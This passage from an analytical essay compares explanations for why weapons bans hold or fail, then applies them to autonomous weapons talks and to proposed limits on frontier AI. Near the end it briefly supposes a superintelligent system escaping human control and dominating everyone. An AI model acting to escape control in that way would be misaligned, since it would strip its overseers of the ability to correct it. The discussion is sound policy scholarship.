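| United States and nuclear weapons in Korea, 1950–53 | Restraint | Contradicted | Predicted | Contradicted | Silent | Silent | Predicted |
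| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | Violation | Contradicted | Contradicted | Silent | Silent | Predicted | Predicted |
| Russian and American destruction of chemical weapons, 1997–2023 | Restraint | Predicted | Predicted | Silent | Silent | Predicted | Contradicted |
| Five withdrawals from the mine ban, 2025–26 | Withdrawal | Silent | Contradicted | Predicted | Silent | Silent | Predicted |
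| **Predicted : contradicted** | | 3 : 5 | 4 : 4 | 3 : 4 | 3 : 2 | 2 : 0 | 6 : 4 |

The explanation based on the number of capable actors makes the most correct predictions, but mainly because it predicts trouble in nine of the ten rows. Someone who always expected the rule to fail would have been right in five of the nine cases other than Japan, where the outcome was mixed.

The verification account has no errors because it does not apply to the eight cases in which secret cheating was not the issue. The cultural account cannot be applied to half the cases because few armed services have been studied as closely as Legro studied those of Britain and Germany.

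The stigma and retaliation accounts predict opposite outcomes in four rows of the table, and each is right in two. Both of the stigma account's correct predictions concern the United States, which Tannenwald suspected was an easy case. One of the retaliation account's correct predictions concerns Japan, where the comparison is within one army, and that is better evidence than a comparison between different countries in different wars.

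Some marks could easily change. Germany's gas attack in 1915 counts against fear of retaliation, but a commander who hoped to break through at once might reasonably have ignored a reply that was months away. Changing this mark would take retaliation's record from three successes and four failures to four successes and three failures. The record also depends on the choice of rows. Adding the gas attacks by Spain, Italy, Egypt and Iraq would give retaliation four more successes, while adding the wars in which gas was not used against Finland, Norway and Greece would give it three more failures.

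### Do states ban only the weapons they do not want?

A strong rival to all six accounts is that states prohibit weapons they have little use for. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspected something similar of treaties in general. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a Washington think tank's study of past weapons agreements, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call military value the most important influence on whether states want a ban. They report that the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof reached much the same view.

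This explanation, that a ban's survival depends on whether states want the weapon, fits seven of the ten episodes and fails in two, a better record than any of the six accounts. Germany wanted submarines and Britain wanted bombers, while neither wanted gas. The Soviet government wanted biological weapons. Russia and the United States had lost interest in their chemical stocks before they destroyed them, and the states that left the mine ban had begun to want mines again. The explanation fails for Japan, whose general staff wanted gas in the Marianas, and for the United States in 1945, when General Marshall thought gas would help clear caves. Korea is unclear, because the American chiefs saw few good targets for the atomic bomb in 1950 but more use for it by 1953.

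In hindsight, though, one can easily conclude that an army never really wanted the weapon it gave up. Three bans that were not used to develop the other accounts allow a fresh test.

#### Explosives from balloons, 1899

The ban on dropping explosives from balloons fits the military-utility explanation almost perfectly. In 1899 nobody could steer a balloon well enough to hit targets reliably. William Crozier, an American army officer at The Hague, proposed limiting the ban to five years because a better airship might be useful in battle. Governments therefore gave up the weapon only for as long as they expected it to be ineffective.

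By the time the powers met again at The Hague in 1907, the Wright brothers had flown and Germany had working airships. Germany, France and Russia were among those that declined to renew the ban on bombing from balloons. In August 1914 a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany was no longer bound by the balloon ban, although Scharre and Lamberth present the raid as defiance of the Hague prohibitions. A separate 1907 rule forbade attacks on undefended towns, but Liège was a fortress.

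#### Environmental modification, 1977

The Environmental Modification Convention forbids hostile use of techniques that change the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", such as causing an earthquake or a drought. The United States had renounced such methods in 1972, and its Senate called for a treaty. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty has no inspectors and directs complaints to the United Nations Security Council.

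The clean record of the ban on environmental weapons shows very little about norms, since no army is known to have been tempted to break it. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban as a success and say that such weapons would undoubtedly have military value. That would be true of a reliable weapon, but nobody had one. Between 1967 and 1972, the United States seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to wash out North Vietnam's supply routes, but it could never clearly show that the extra rain did so. The convention also sets a high threshold and may not even cover rain-making on that scale.

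#### Blinding lasers, 1995

Lasers are a harder case for the military-utility explanation, because the world's strongest armed forces were developing them. According to Human Rights Watch (1995), the US Army wanted about 2,500 LCMS rifle-mounted lasers. Drollette (2014) recalls that Human Rights Watch identified at least ten American programmes of concern. American military lawyers had concluded that blinding soldiers on purpose was lawful, and Human Rights Watch described the United States as one of the main opponents of a ban.

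Supporters had sought a ban on blinding laser weapons for years. Sweden proposed one twice in 1988 without success, according to a document in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC then convened experts, who disagreed at their last meeting, in April 1991, about whether existing law already forbade blinding. According to the ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the great majority nevertheless wanted a specific rule.

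In early 1995 the US Marines took another laser weapon, the Saber 203, to Somalia. Senior Pentagon officials reportedly stopped its experimental use at the last moment for "humane reasons". The Pentagon reviewed its policy that summer, and in the autumn the United States joined 43 other states in approving the ban. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) called this a stunning reversal of a 22-year-old policy and credited it to officials at the highest level of the Clinton administration.

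The claim that nobody wanted the weapon is therefore wrong, but no army plan depended on it. The army admitted in April 1995 that it had not yet worked out tactics for using LCMS. The ban also restricts armies only slightly. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to dazzle soldiers temporarily, attack optical equipment and aim weapons, even if someone loses his sight as a result. But the ban's narrow scope does not explain why officials halted the Somalia experiment before any treaty existed. They probably did so out of moral discomfort, reinforced by doubts inside the military about whether it had a policy for such weapons.

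### A useful weapon that armies gave up

Expanding bullets are better evidence against the military-utility explanation. Police forces and hunters prefer them because they stop the target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone behind. Armies would gain something from both effects, and British officers on the Indian frontier had demanded such bullets for that reason. Yet Scharre and Lamberth find that armies have generally kept to the 1899 ban, which has no inspectors. The United States never joined the ban and disputes that it binds every country. American forces have used expanding bullets in hostage rescues and counter-terrorism but do not generally issue them.

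The moral case for banning expanding bullets in war is odd, since governments let police fire them at citizens. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the ban's survival partly to path dependence, meaning that earlier choices shape later ones. States had already banned exploding bullets in 1868, and the ban on expanding bullets extended that idea. Fear of retaliation may also help sustain the ban, because any army could issue expanding bullets within months, but it cannot explain why armies mostly don't use them against insurgents.

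Defenders of the military-utility explanation can reply that armies lost little by giving up expanding bullets. Soldiers need bullets that pierce helmets and body armour, and an ordinary rifle round already wounds badly. This is a fair point, and it narrows the explanation to a more believable claim, that states will give up a useful weapon if they have a tolerable substitute. Gas fits this version too. Even a weak gas attack forces the enemy to fight in masks, which limit soldiers' vision and spoil their aim. Scharre and Lamberth argue that if usefulness were all that mattered, far more armies would use gas.

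### A wider comparison

Scharre and Lamberth's appendix lists 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They judge that six failed outright and three were short-lived. They say three Cold War agreements collapsed when more than two powers came to matter. They do not know how three ancient rules fared. They count most of the rest as successful to some degree.

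They divide the influences into two groups. Whether states want a ban depends on the weapon's military value and on how horrible it seems. Whether the ban can work depends on four things:

- how clear the line is
- whether armies can obey the rule in practice
- whether states can see what others are doing
- how many states have to agree

They add that a treaty's legal status seems to make little difference, and that fear of enemy retaliation restrains armies in wartime much more than foreign disapproval does.

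The ten episodes support the number of actors as an explanation less strongly than the list suggests. Tokugawa Japan almost gave up firearms for some 250 years, while a single government controlled the gunsmiths and faced no serious foreign enemy. Henry VIII restricted guns in England in 1523 but reversed course in 1543, when he went to war with France. The church's ban on using crossbows against Christians failed within decades because many rulers could get crossbows and each had enemies who might get them first.

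Clarity is the most useful addition. Scharre and Lamberth find that outright bans tend to last longer than rules allowing a weapon against some targets and not others. The limits on submarines and bombing were of the second kind, as was a 1980 agreement that let armies lay mines if they kept them away from civilians. This distinction helps explain why the submarine rule failed first, even though it was the most specific of the three rules Legro studied. It was precise but not simple, because it set out in detail how captains could use submarines, whereas "no gas" banned any use of the weapon.

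The two studies disagree about the submarine war. Scharre and Lamberth say the rule was almost impossible to obey, since a submarine that surfaced to give a warning exposed itself to guns, ramming and radio reports. That explains well why the rule never recovered and why Britain eventually gave it up too, but it is a poor explanation of the first breach. Lemp was in no danger when he torpedoed the *Athenia*, and the British countermeasures came afterwards. The training that Legro describes explains his attack better.

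The two comparisons also measure different things. Scharre and Lamberth call the Biological Weapons Convention as a whole generally successful, with exceptions. The table lists the Soviet programme as a plain violation because it covers one government's conduct. Both descriptions can be accurate if most members never wanted the weapon and the one that did kept making it.

They were right about one case before it happened. In 2022 they wrote that many governments may have felt they were giving up mines they were not using, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine might make other states doubt whether giving up mines was a good bargain. They noted that in 2014 Finland and Ukraine had both raised the possibility of withdrawing. Finland has since left, and Ukraine has announced a suspension. Because they wrote this before those decisions, it deserves more weight than several explanations written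 afterwards.

### How much can so few cases show?

The table's ten episodes can cover at most ten of the 64 possible combinations of six conditions, each present or absent. Five of the episodes come from the same few years of one war, and some people took part in several. The British air force's faith in explosive bombs, for instance, both encouraged the raids on Germany and discouraged the use of gas, so counting these as two separate successes for the cultural explanation overstates the evidence.

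Chance could produce most of the scores. The stigma explanation got four out of eight right, the average result of coin flips. The military-utility explanation got seven out of nine, but coin flips would match or beat that about 9 percent of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because whoever fills in such a table already knows the outcomes.

Several possible causes of restraint are often present at once. Four accounts correctly predict that Britain and Germany would not use gas on each other in the Second World War, so the case cannot show which of the four causes was necessary. Morrow's larger data set helps test the reciprocity account by comparing hundreds of relationships between enemies, but he did not measure stigma or military culture.

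The surviving records will also tend to understate the influence of stigma and culture. A staff that studies a gas attack and rejects it for fear of retaliation leaves documents, but an officer who never proposes one, because he finds it repugnant or because it never occurs to him, leaves none. The records can mislead about retaliation too, since much of the evidence on Japan is testimony from officials who feared prosecution.

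### A division of labour

The accounts don't always compete, because they partly answer different questions. Stigma helps explain which weapons people set apart. Armies had no military reason to treat suffocation as worse than burning, but setting gas apart gave Britain and Germany a clear limit to observe. Fear of retaliation then enforces such limits between enemies who can do each other equal harm. Culture affects how willing a military service is to break a limit, and so how strong the threat of retaliation must be to deter it. Verification matters most for promises not to possess or develop a weapon.

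This combination fits Japan, where many commanders disliked gas and the army overrode them only against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. It also fits the Soviet biological weapons programme, since the government wanted the weapons and nobody could check whether it was making them.

But a theory with four parts can explain almost anything if we choose the part after seeing the result, so it is useful only if it specifies in advance when a ban will fail. It predicts that a ban on use is most likely to be broken when a service has the weapon ready, needs it badly and faces an enemy who cannot retaliate. American restraint in 1945 is some evidence against this, though the army was not fully ready because gas was in short supply in the Pacific. It would seriously weaken the theory if an army that was ready and desperate refrained for years from using a banned weapon against an enemy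 who could not retaliate.

For bans on use, the best single guide to whether a ban will last is how much the armed forces want the weapon. Fear of retaliation comes second. It ranks above stigma, despite a slightly worse score in the table, because it explains why Japan treated two enemies differently, and Iraq's conduct in the 1980s and in 1991 follows the same pattern. Stigma, in third place, is the best explanation of American restraint in Korea, and probably of the halted laser experiment, but stigma alone has rarely had to restrain a government under great pressure. Culture is close behind and might rank higher if more historians studied it. It also partly explains how much the armed forces want a weapon, because a service's beliefs help determine its preferences. The number of capable actors and the norm life cycle come last, although the life cycle remains the best account of how states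 come to join a ban.

For bans on possession and development, verification becomes the second most important factor, after how much a state wants the weapon. The evidence is thin. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since the Second World War, but only two major ones in other fields, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Russia suspended its part in the European treaty in 2007, and inspectors could not prevent it.

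We can be fairly confident that military demand and fear of retaliation both matter, since each explains cases that the other cannot. We are much less certain whether stigma or culture should rank higher, and one well-documented new case could reverse their order.

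## What do the accounts predict about autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, according to GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts who discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva. Once someone activates the weapon, its sensors and a stored description of the target determine what it strikes and when. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify if its operator chooses each target. Some weapons have qualified for decades. Israel's Harpy, on the market since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into the radar.

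The effort to restrict autonomous weapons is still under way, so nobody can fit a theory to its outcome. Its organizers borrowed heavily from the landmine campaign, but the major armies seem to want autonomous weapons more than they wanted mines in 1997, and autonomous weapons are harder for outsiders to identify. No specific ban is in force yet, so no government can break one. We can still use each account to predict whether states will agree on a ban and whether armies will hold back in the meantime.

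### From a campaign report to a two-year mandate

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a ban on autonomous weapons in their report *Losing Humanity*. A coalition of campaign groups, now known as Stop Killer Robots, started work in London in April 2013. A month later, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments for a moratorium. Chesterman (2026) says in *Architecture Without an Architect* that this call helped put the subject on the international agenda.

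In 2014 governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that contains the protocol on blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a review conference in 2016 set up a group of experts on them. The next review conference, in 2021, failed to agree on starting negotiations.

The experts finished their latest mandate in September 2026 with a report that every government accepted. Their chairman called the result "monumental", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed text describes the weapons, requires human judgement and control so that their use complies with the law, and lists ways of reducing risks. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.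 Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among them. The final version no longer mentions ethics, whether a weapon is predictable and its decisions traceable, or how weapons are designed and developed. A treaty based on it might therefore restrict only the use of autonomous weapons and leave armies free to build and store them, as the Geneva Protocol did with gas.

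Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the review conference that followed in November by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Early on 21 November, governments agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

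### How many states want a treaty?

The number of states in support depends on what they are asked to do. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states that favour a binding treaty in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). By September, 76 had said they were ready to move to negotiations. Seven countries proposed starting them before the November conference met, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

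Even the lower figure of 76 is more than a third of the world's states, the level at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm might tip. But the General Assembly votes show no cascade. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) reports 164 votes for the first resolution, and the group gives 161 for the next year's. Support has barely changed since the first vote, and the states that matter most have not joined.

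The five votes against the 2026 resolution came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had voted for the first resolution in 2023, which asked for little more than a report. Its position has hardened at least partly because the resolutions now ask for more. At the November conference, the United States preferred non-binding guidelines and proposed taking five years to write them.

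The positions of other important states are less clear. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing The Guardian, lists France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of binding law. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for negotiating it. Both reports could be partly right if France and Germany want negotiations but prefer a non-binding result. RBC-Ukraine also counts China and Ukraine among the states that support a new protocol or are open to one. In its September statement, China was more guarded and asked only for a next step that everyone could accept.

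The life cycle model therefore predicts well only if we count critical states rather than all states, much as with the ban on nuclear weapons. A simpler explanation for the deadlock is that the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members, including Russia, could have blocked an agreement alone.

### A public that objects until it hears the case for the weapon

If people already found autonomous weapons repugnant, the stigma account would predict that governments would be embarrassed to own them. Polls seem at first to show this repugnance. In 2018, the research company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries for the campaign. Of the respondents, 61 percent opposed using these weapons in war and 22 percent were in favour. Two-thirds of the opponents said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line.

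That question, however, gave people no reason to want the weapon. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) asked Americans about different circumstances. They became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so. Press, Sagan and Valentino had found that aversion to nuclear weapons was similarly conditional. Autonomous weapons, though, lack nuclear weapons' eighty years of non-use, and an army that wants them will nearly always be able to say that they save its soldiers.

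Governments have not treated autonomous weapons as shameful either. North Korea boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system a few days before the November conference. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathize with its defence against Russia. States were similarly tolerant when the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions.

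A narrower norm, that humans should keep control over these weapons, does seem to have taken hold. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no need for new restrictions, but it also called human control an important element in complying with the law, and said each state should decide what form that control takes. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this is modest evidence of a norm, because a government that rejects the treaty still feels obliged to endorse its central idea. But a rule that every state may interpret for itself will not stop many attacks. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues would call this a dispute about application, and the powers concerned have an interest in never settling it.

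### What armies are doing

The war in Ukraine gives both sides a strong reason to want autonomy. Each jams the radio links of the other's drones, and a drone that loses its link usually misses. Engineers have responded with software that locks onto a target the pilot has picked and flies the last part of the attack, even if the signal is lost. Under the experts' definition, that drone is not autonomous, because a person chose the target. But the same camera and processor could search an area for anything that looks like a tank.

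Sources disagree about how far armies have gone beyond this. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". Experts cited by IBTimes UK say there is no evidence yet that anyone is using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times say that drones have struck targets independently in some conflicts but that widespread use has not begun. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a Harpy would meet one and not another.

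The trend toward autonomy is clearer than its extent. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. The rival explanation based on military demand predicts this shift, and Russia openly told the September meeting that it saw great advantages in the weapons.

Fear of retaliation has not kept Russia and Ukraine from using autonomous drones, though each can retaliate in kind. In the repeated game, the threat of retaliation deters an army only if mutual use would leave it worse off, as mutual use of gas often did. An army that expects autonomous drones to spare its own soldiers and keep working despite jamming may think it will be no worse off even if the enemy has them too.

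Military culture has so far both restrained and permitted autonomy in weapons. Officers want to know what their weapons will hit, and since 2012 the US Defense Department has required that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But it has never defined "appropriate" as approval of every strike. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while a person still decides whether to attack. If they are right, habits of command may be limiting autonomy more than diplomacy has. Officers could accept more autonomy once the software proves reliable, or once enemy drones arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

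### What an inspector would see

An inspector cannot reliably tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one by looking at it. The two may have the same airframe, camera, processor and warhead, and differ only in software that a technician can replace in minutes. The inspector would have to read the code to be certain, which would also reveal what the weapon recognizes and how to fool it. This is a particularly severe form of the conflict between proof and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Even if a state let inspectors read its code, it could load a different version the next day.

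Autonomous weapons also differ from most earlier weapons, whose use was far easier to observe than their possession. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, but a drone strike looks the same to its victims whether a pilot or a program selected the target, and the wreckage shows at most what the drone was able to do. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Other states would therefore often not know that there was a breach to respond to.

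In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial remedy in which each weapon would keep a sealed record of who authorized every attack, and the state would publish only a digital fingerprint of that record. If later accused, the state could open the record and prove that a person had chosen the target, without exposing anything else. This would help an honest government clear its name, but a government could cheat by leaving the recorder off some of its drones. The loss of any reference to traceability in September makes such a scheme less likely.

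The verification account predicts that states will not reach a binding agreement, and so far they have not. But the evidence that verification is the reason is weak. When Russia explained its opposition in September, it said that existing law was sufficient and that the weapons were useful, and it did not mention verification. A government with those objections could oppose a ban even if compliance could be verified.

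The number of actors that could build autonomous weapons is another reason for pessimism. An armed group can build a crude autonomous drone from commercial parts, while only a state can build an arsenal of long-range missiles. Anews reports a warning from the UN human rights office that weapons which target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organizations. A treaty would not bind criminals directly, and their drones would give governments another argument for keeping their own. But this account predicts that limits on almost any weapon will run into trouble, so being right about autonomous weapons is only weak evidence for it.

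### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, argued in 2020 that the campaign against autonomous weapons had relied too heavily on what worked against landmines. Sauer belongs to a committee that co-founded the campaign, and in *Stepping back from the brink* he calls regulation difficult but feasible.

Rosert and Sauer's main objection is that autonomy is a function armies can add to many different weapons, some of them purely defensive, whereas a mine is an object that a government can count and destroy. *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Rosert works, summarizes the conclusion that autonomous weapons cannot be banned as a category. Rosert and Sauer would instead have states accept a positive duty to keep humans in control of the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target.

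In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer also object to the campaign's central argument. The mine campaign said that mines cannot tell a soldier from a child, and campaigners said the same of robots. Rosert and Sauer point out that this argument makes a weapon acceptable as soon as someone believes it can tell the difference, which software may eventually be able to do, unlike a mine. They prefer to argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

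The 2026 talks support them on this point. Russia claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war are meant to prevent. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser quoted by IBTimes UK, replied that the systems interpret context poorly and will misidentify targets, but she based this on "the technology we are seeing". Her objection is sound for today's weapons, but better software could remove it. The dignity argument would still apply, though it is more abstract. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of amputees, but a photograph can't show that a program rather than a pilot chose the victim.

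Rosert and Sauer's third recommendation was to stay in the convention but challenge its consensus rule and press for majority voting. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* notes that the mine and cluster munition campaigns each moved to another forum after one failed attempt, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two full cycles of review conferences. It has now stayed for a third cycle.

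Campaigners have defended the older model while changing parts of it. When the 2021 conference failed, UNA-UK, a British group in the campaign, said conditions resembled those that had produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, advises campaigners to adapt their methods but keep their principles. Stop Killer Robots no longer asks for a ban on all autonomous weapons. It wants states to prohibit systems that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, which is close to what Rosert and Sauer proposed. A prohibition is still central to its position, however, and it says the choice of forum matters less than getting started.

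A better argument might have persuaded some hesitant governments, but probably not Russia. Most states could also accept a mine ban without Russia because Russian mines did not threaten them. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers would protect its members much less, because the drones they fear belong to those outside the treaty.

### Two routes to 2028

Supporters could still try to bypass the opposition. Under Article 8 of the convention, if a majority of members agree to a written proposal, the UN must call a negotiating conference open to all states. A majority is 65 members, and Human Rights Watch counts 70 among the states that support negotiations. Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as Canada did over mines. Petrova's work suggests that opposition from the great powers might even help by giving a middle-sized country the chance to lead.

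If they take either route, we will learn little from the number of signatures, because most of the likely signatories have no autonomous weapons to give up. Ukraine would be a much better test, because RBC-Ukraine lists it among the states open to new law and it is fighting a war in which autonomy would help it. The military-demand account predicts that Ukraine would stay out, or sign only a text loose enough to permit what its drones already do. If Ukraine accepted a strict rule and followed it despite Russian jamming, we would have to credit norms with more influence than the record on mines and submarines supports.

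## Which account predicts most about restraint on advanced AI?

A drone that chooses its own targets is still a weapon that armies buy to use against enemies. But the restraints people now propose for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, would stop companies from building products they sell mostly to civilians.

Some proposals would only slow developers down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, suggested a US law making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The same day, the leaders of its competitor OpenAI proposed limiting how much smarter than people superintelligence could be. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

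Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, and have drafted a treaty to do so. The treaty would ban training runs (the computations that produce a model) that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also ban research into more powerful general AI, though people could keep using existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so developers have already exceeded the proposed limit.

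A halt to advanced AI development could last for decades. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that some writers want certain levels of capability never to be developed. A pause of a few months and a permanent ban are so different that the same account may predict one well and the other badly.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Most of the weapons prohibitions that have lasted forbid use. A ban on superintelligence would have to work earlier, while developers are still trying to build it, which makes the history of verification more relevant and the history of gas on the battlefield less so. The closest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated by running a huge secret programme.

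Weapons norms have also survived violations, but a single successful violation might make a ban on superintelligence pointless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state with superintelligence could come to dominate all the others. If the system escaped human control, the system itself might dominate everyone.

One reply is that a lead may not be decisive. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for others to adapt. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. They also cite other writers who think spying would soon let rivals catch up.

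A better reply is that most violations would fall far short of superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would break the proposed limit, but the model would probably be weaker than those already on sale. Other states would still have time to respond, as they did after gas attacks. But this safety margin shrinks as training methods improve, so the objection is weak against a short pause and strong against a permanent ban.

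AI's civilian value is what most weakens the comparison with past weapons bans. No large industry depended on blinding lasers, but according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November. Since how much armed forces want a weapon best predicts whether a ban on it lasts, restraint on AI will probably be harder to sustain than the historical record suggests.

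Chesterman points out that a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. This makes restraint easier in one respect, because a government can regulate its own companies but not a foreign navy.

### What each account predicts

The table includes the rival explanation based on demand, because it fitted the historical cases best.

| Account | What matters | Prediction | What would count against it |
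|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | How much governments and companies want the system | No permanent ban while they expect large gains | Governments give it up while still expecting large and safe gains |
| Norm life cycle | How many states accept a limit, and which | No binding limit until the United States and China take up the cause | Both accept one, along with most other states, and their developers carry on regardless |
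| Moral stigma | How repugnant people find the attempt to build it | Restraint only where the attempt is shameful | Governments build it openly despite strong and settled public revulsion |
| Fear of retaliation | Whether rivals can respond before a cheat wins for good | Restraint while a lead can still be reversed | A state that expects a lasting win holds back for years |
| Organizational culture | What developers plan for and reward | Pauses to repair particular faults, then a return to training | A developer gives up its next flagship model after repairing the faults |
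| Verification | Whether others can detect secret training in time | No lasting agreement without monitoring of chips | States keep a binding limit for years without monitoring |
| Number of capable actors | How many could train such a system | A pause lasts only until the nearest outsider catches up | A ban holds after dozens of actors could break it |

### Campaigners who build the product

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They wanted the means to slow down if that proved necessary, but did not ask for a ban or a pause.

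In late 2025, tens of thousands of people went further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed the idea within nine hours.

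The landmine campaign began among people who neither made nor used mines. Insiders who campaign against their own product know it better, but they also invite suspicion. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb costs that small ones cannot. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas AI regulation is a very public subject. Both may be partly right, since a rule can protect the public and also suit the company that proposed it.

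Physicists tried something similar before the atomic bomb existed, when Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study that found he had limited or ambiguous success at best.

The evidence for stigma is weaker than the evidence for a campaign. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain, but finds little data from most other countries. People can also support limits on AI without being revolted by it, and their support might weaken when they hear about possible medical cures or the threat of a Chinese lead, as Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons did. Investors do not seem to find frontier AI shameful either, since Anthropic's share price rose 16 percent on the day Amodei published his November essay.

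A narrower norm, that humans must stay in control of AI, has more support. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on it. OpenAI's leaders say they would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by creating it. But a developer can accept this norm and keep building, as long as it believes its own safeguards work.

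### Would anyone answer a cheat?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy so that whether it pauses depends on its lead over competitors. The reciprocity account predicts something close to this, since a company that stops while its rivals continue gains little safety and loses business.

The account has more trouble with a lead that lasts. In the repeated game, a violator gets T in the first round and P in every later one, because the victim retaliates. Suppose instead that a violation has a probability w of winning for good, in which case the violator keeps getting T. Its average payoff in each later round is then wT + (1 − w)P, and the condition for restraint becomes:

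d ≥ (T − R) / [(1 − w)(T − P)]

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the required weight on the next round rises from 0.5 when w is 0 to 0.67 when w is 0.25 and 1 when w is 0.5. No government is patient enough to give the next round a weight of 1.

The result changes if winning is dangerous for the winner. Suppose the winner has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its system, and values that outcome at −20 a round. Winning is then worth an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. With w still at 0.5, the required weight falls from 1 to about 0.62. A government that takes the danger seriously therefore has a selfish reason to keep the ban, even if nobody could retaliate.

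The same belief makes one form of retaliation less credible. A state that thinks racing to superintelligence could kill everyone would endanger itself by racing in response to a rival's cheating, so its rivals may doubt that it would.

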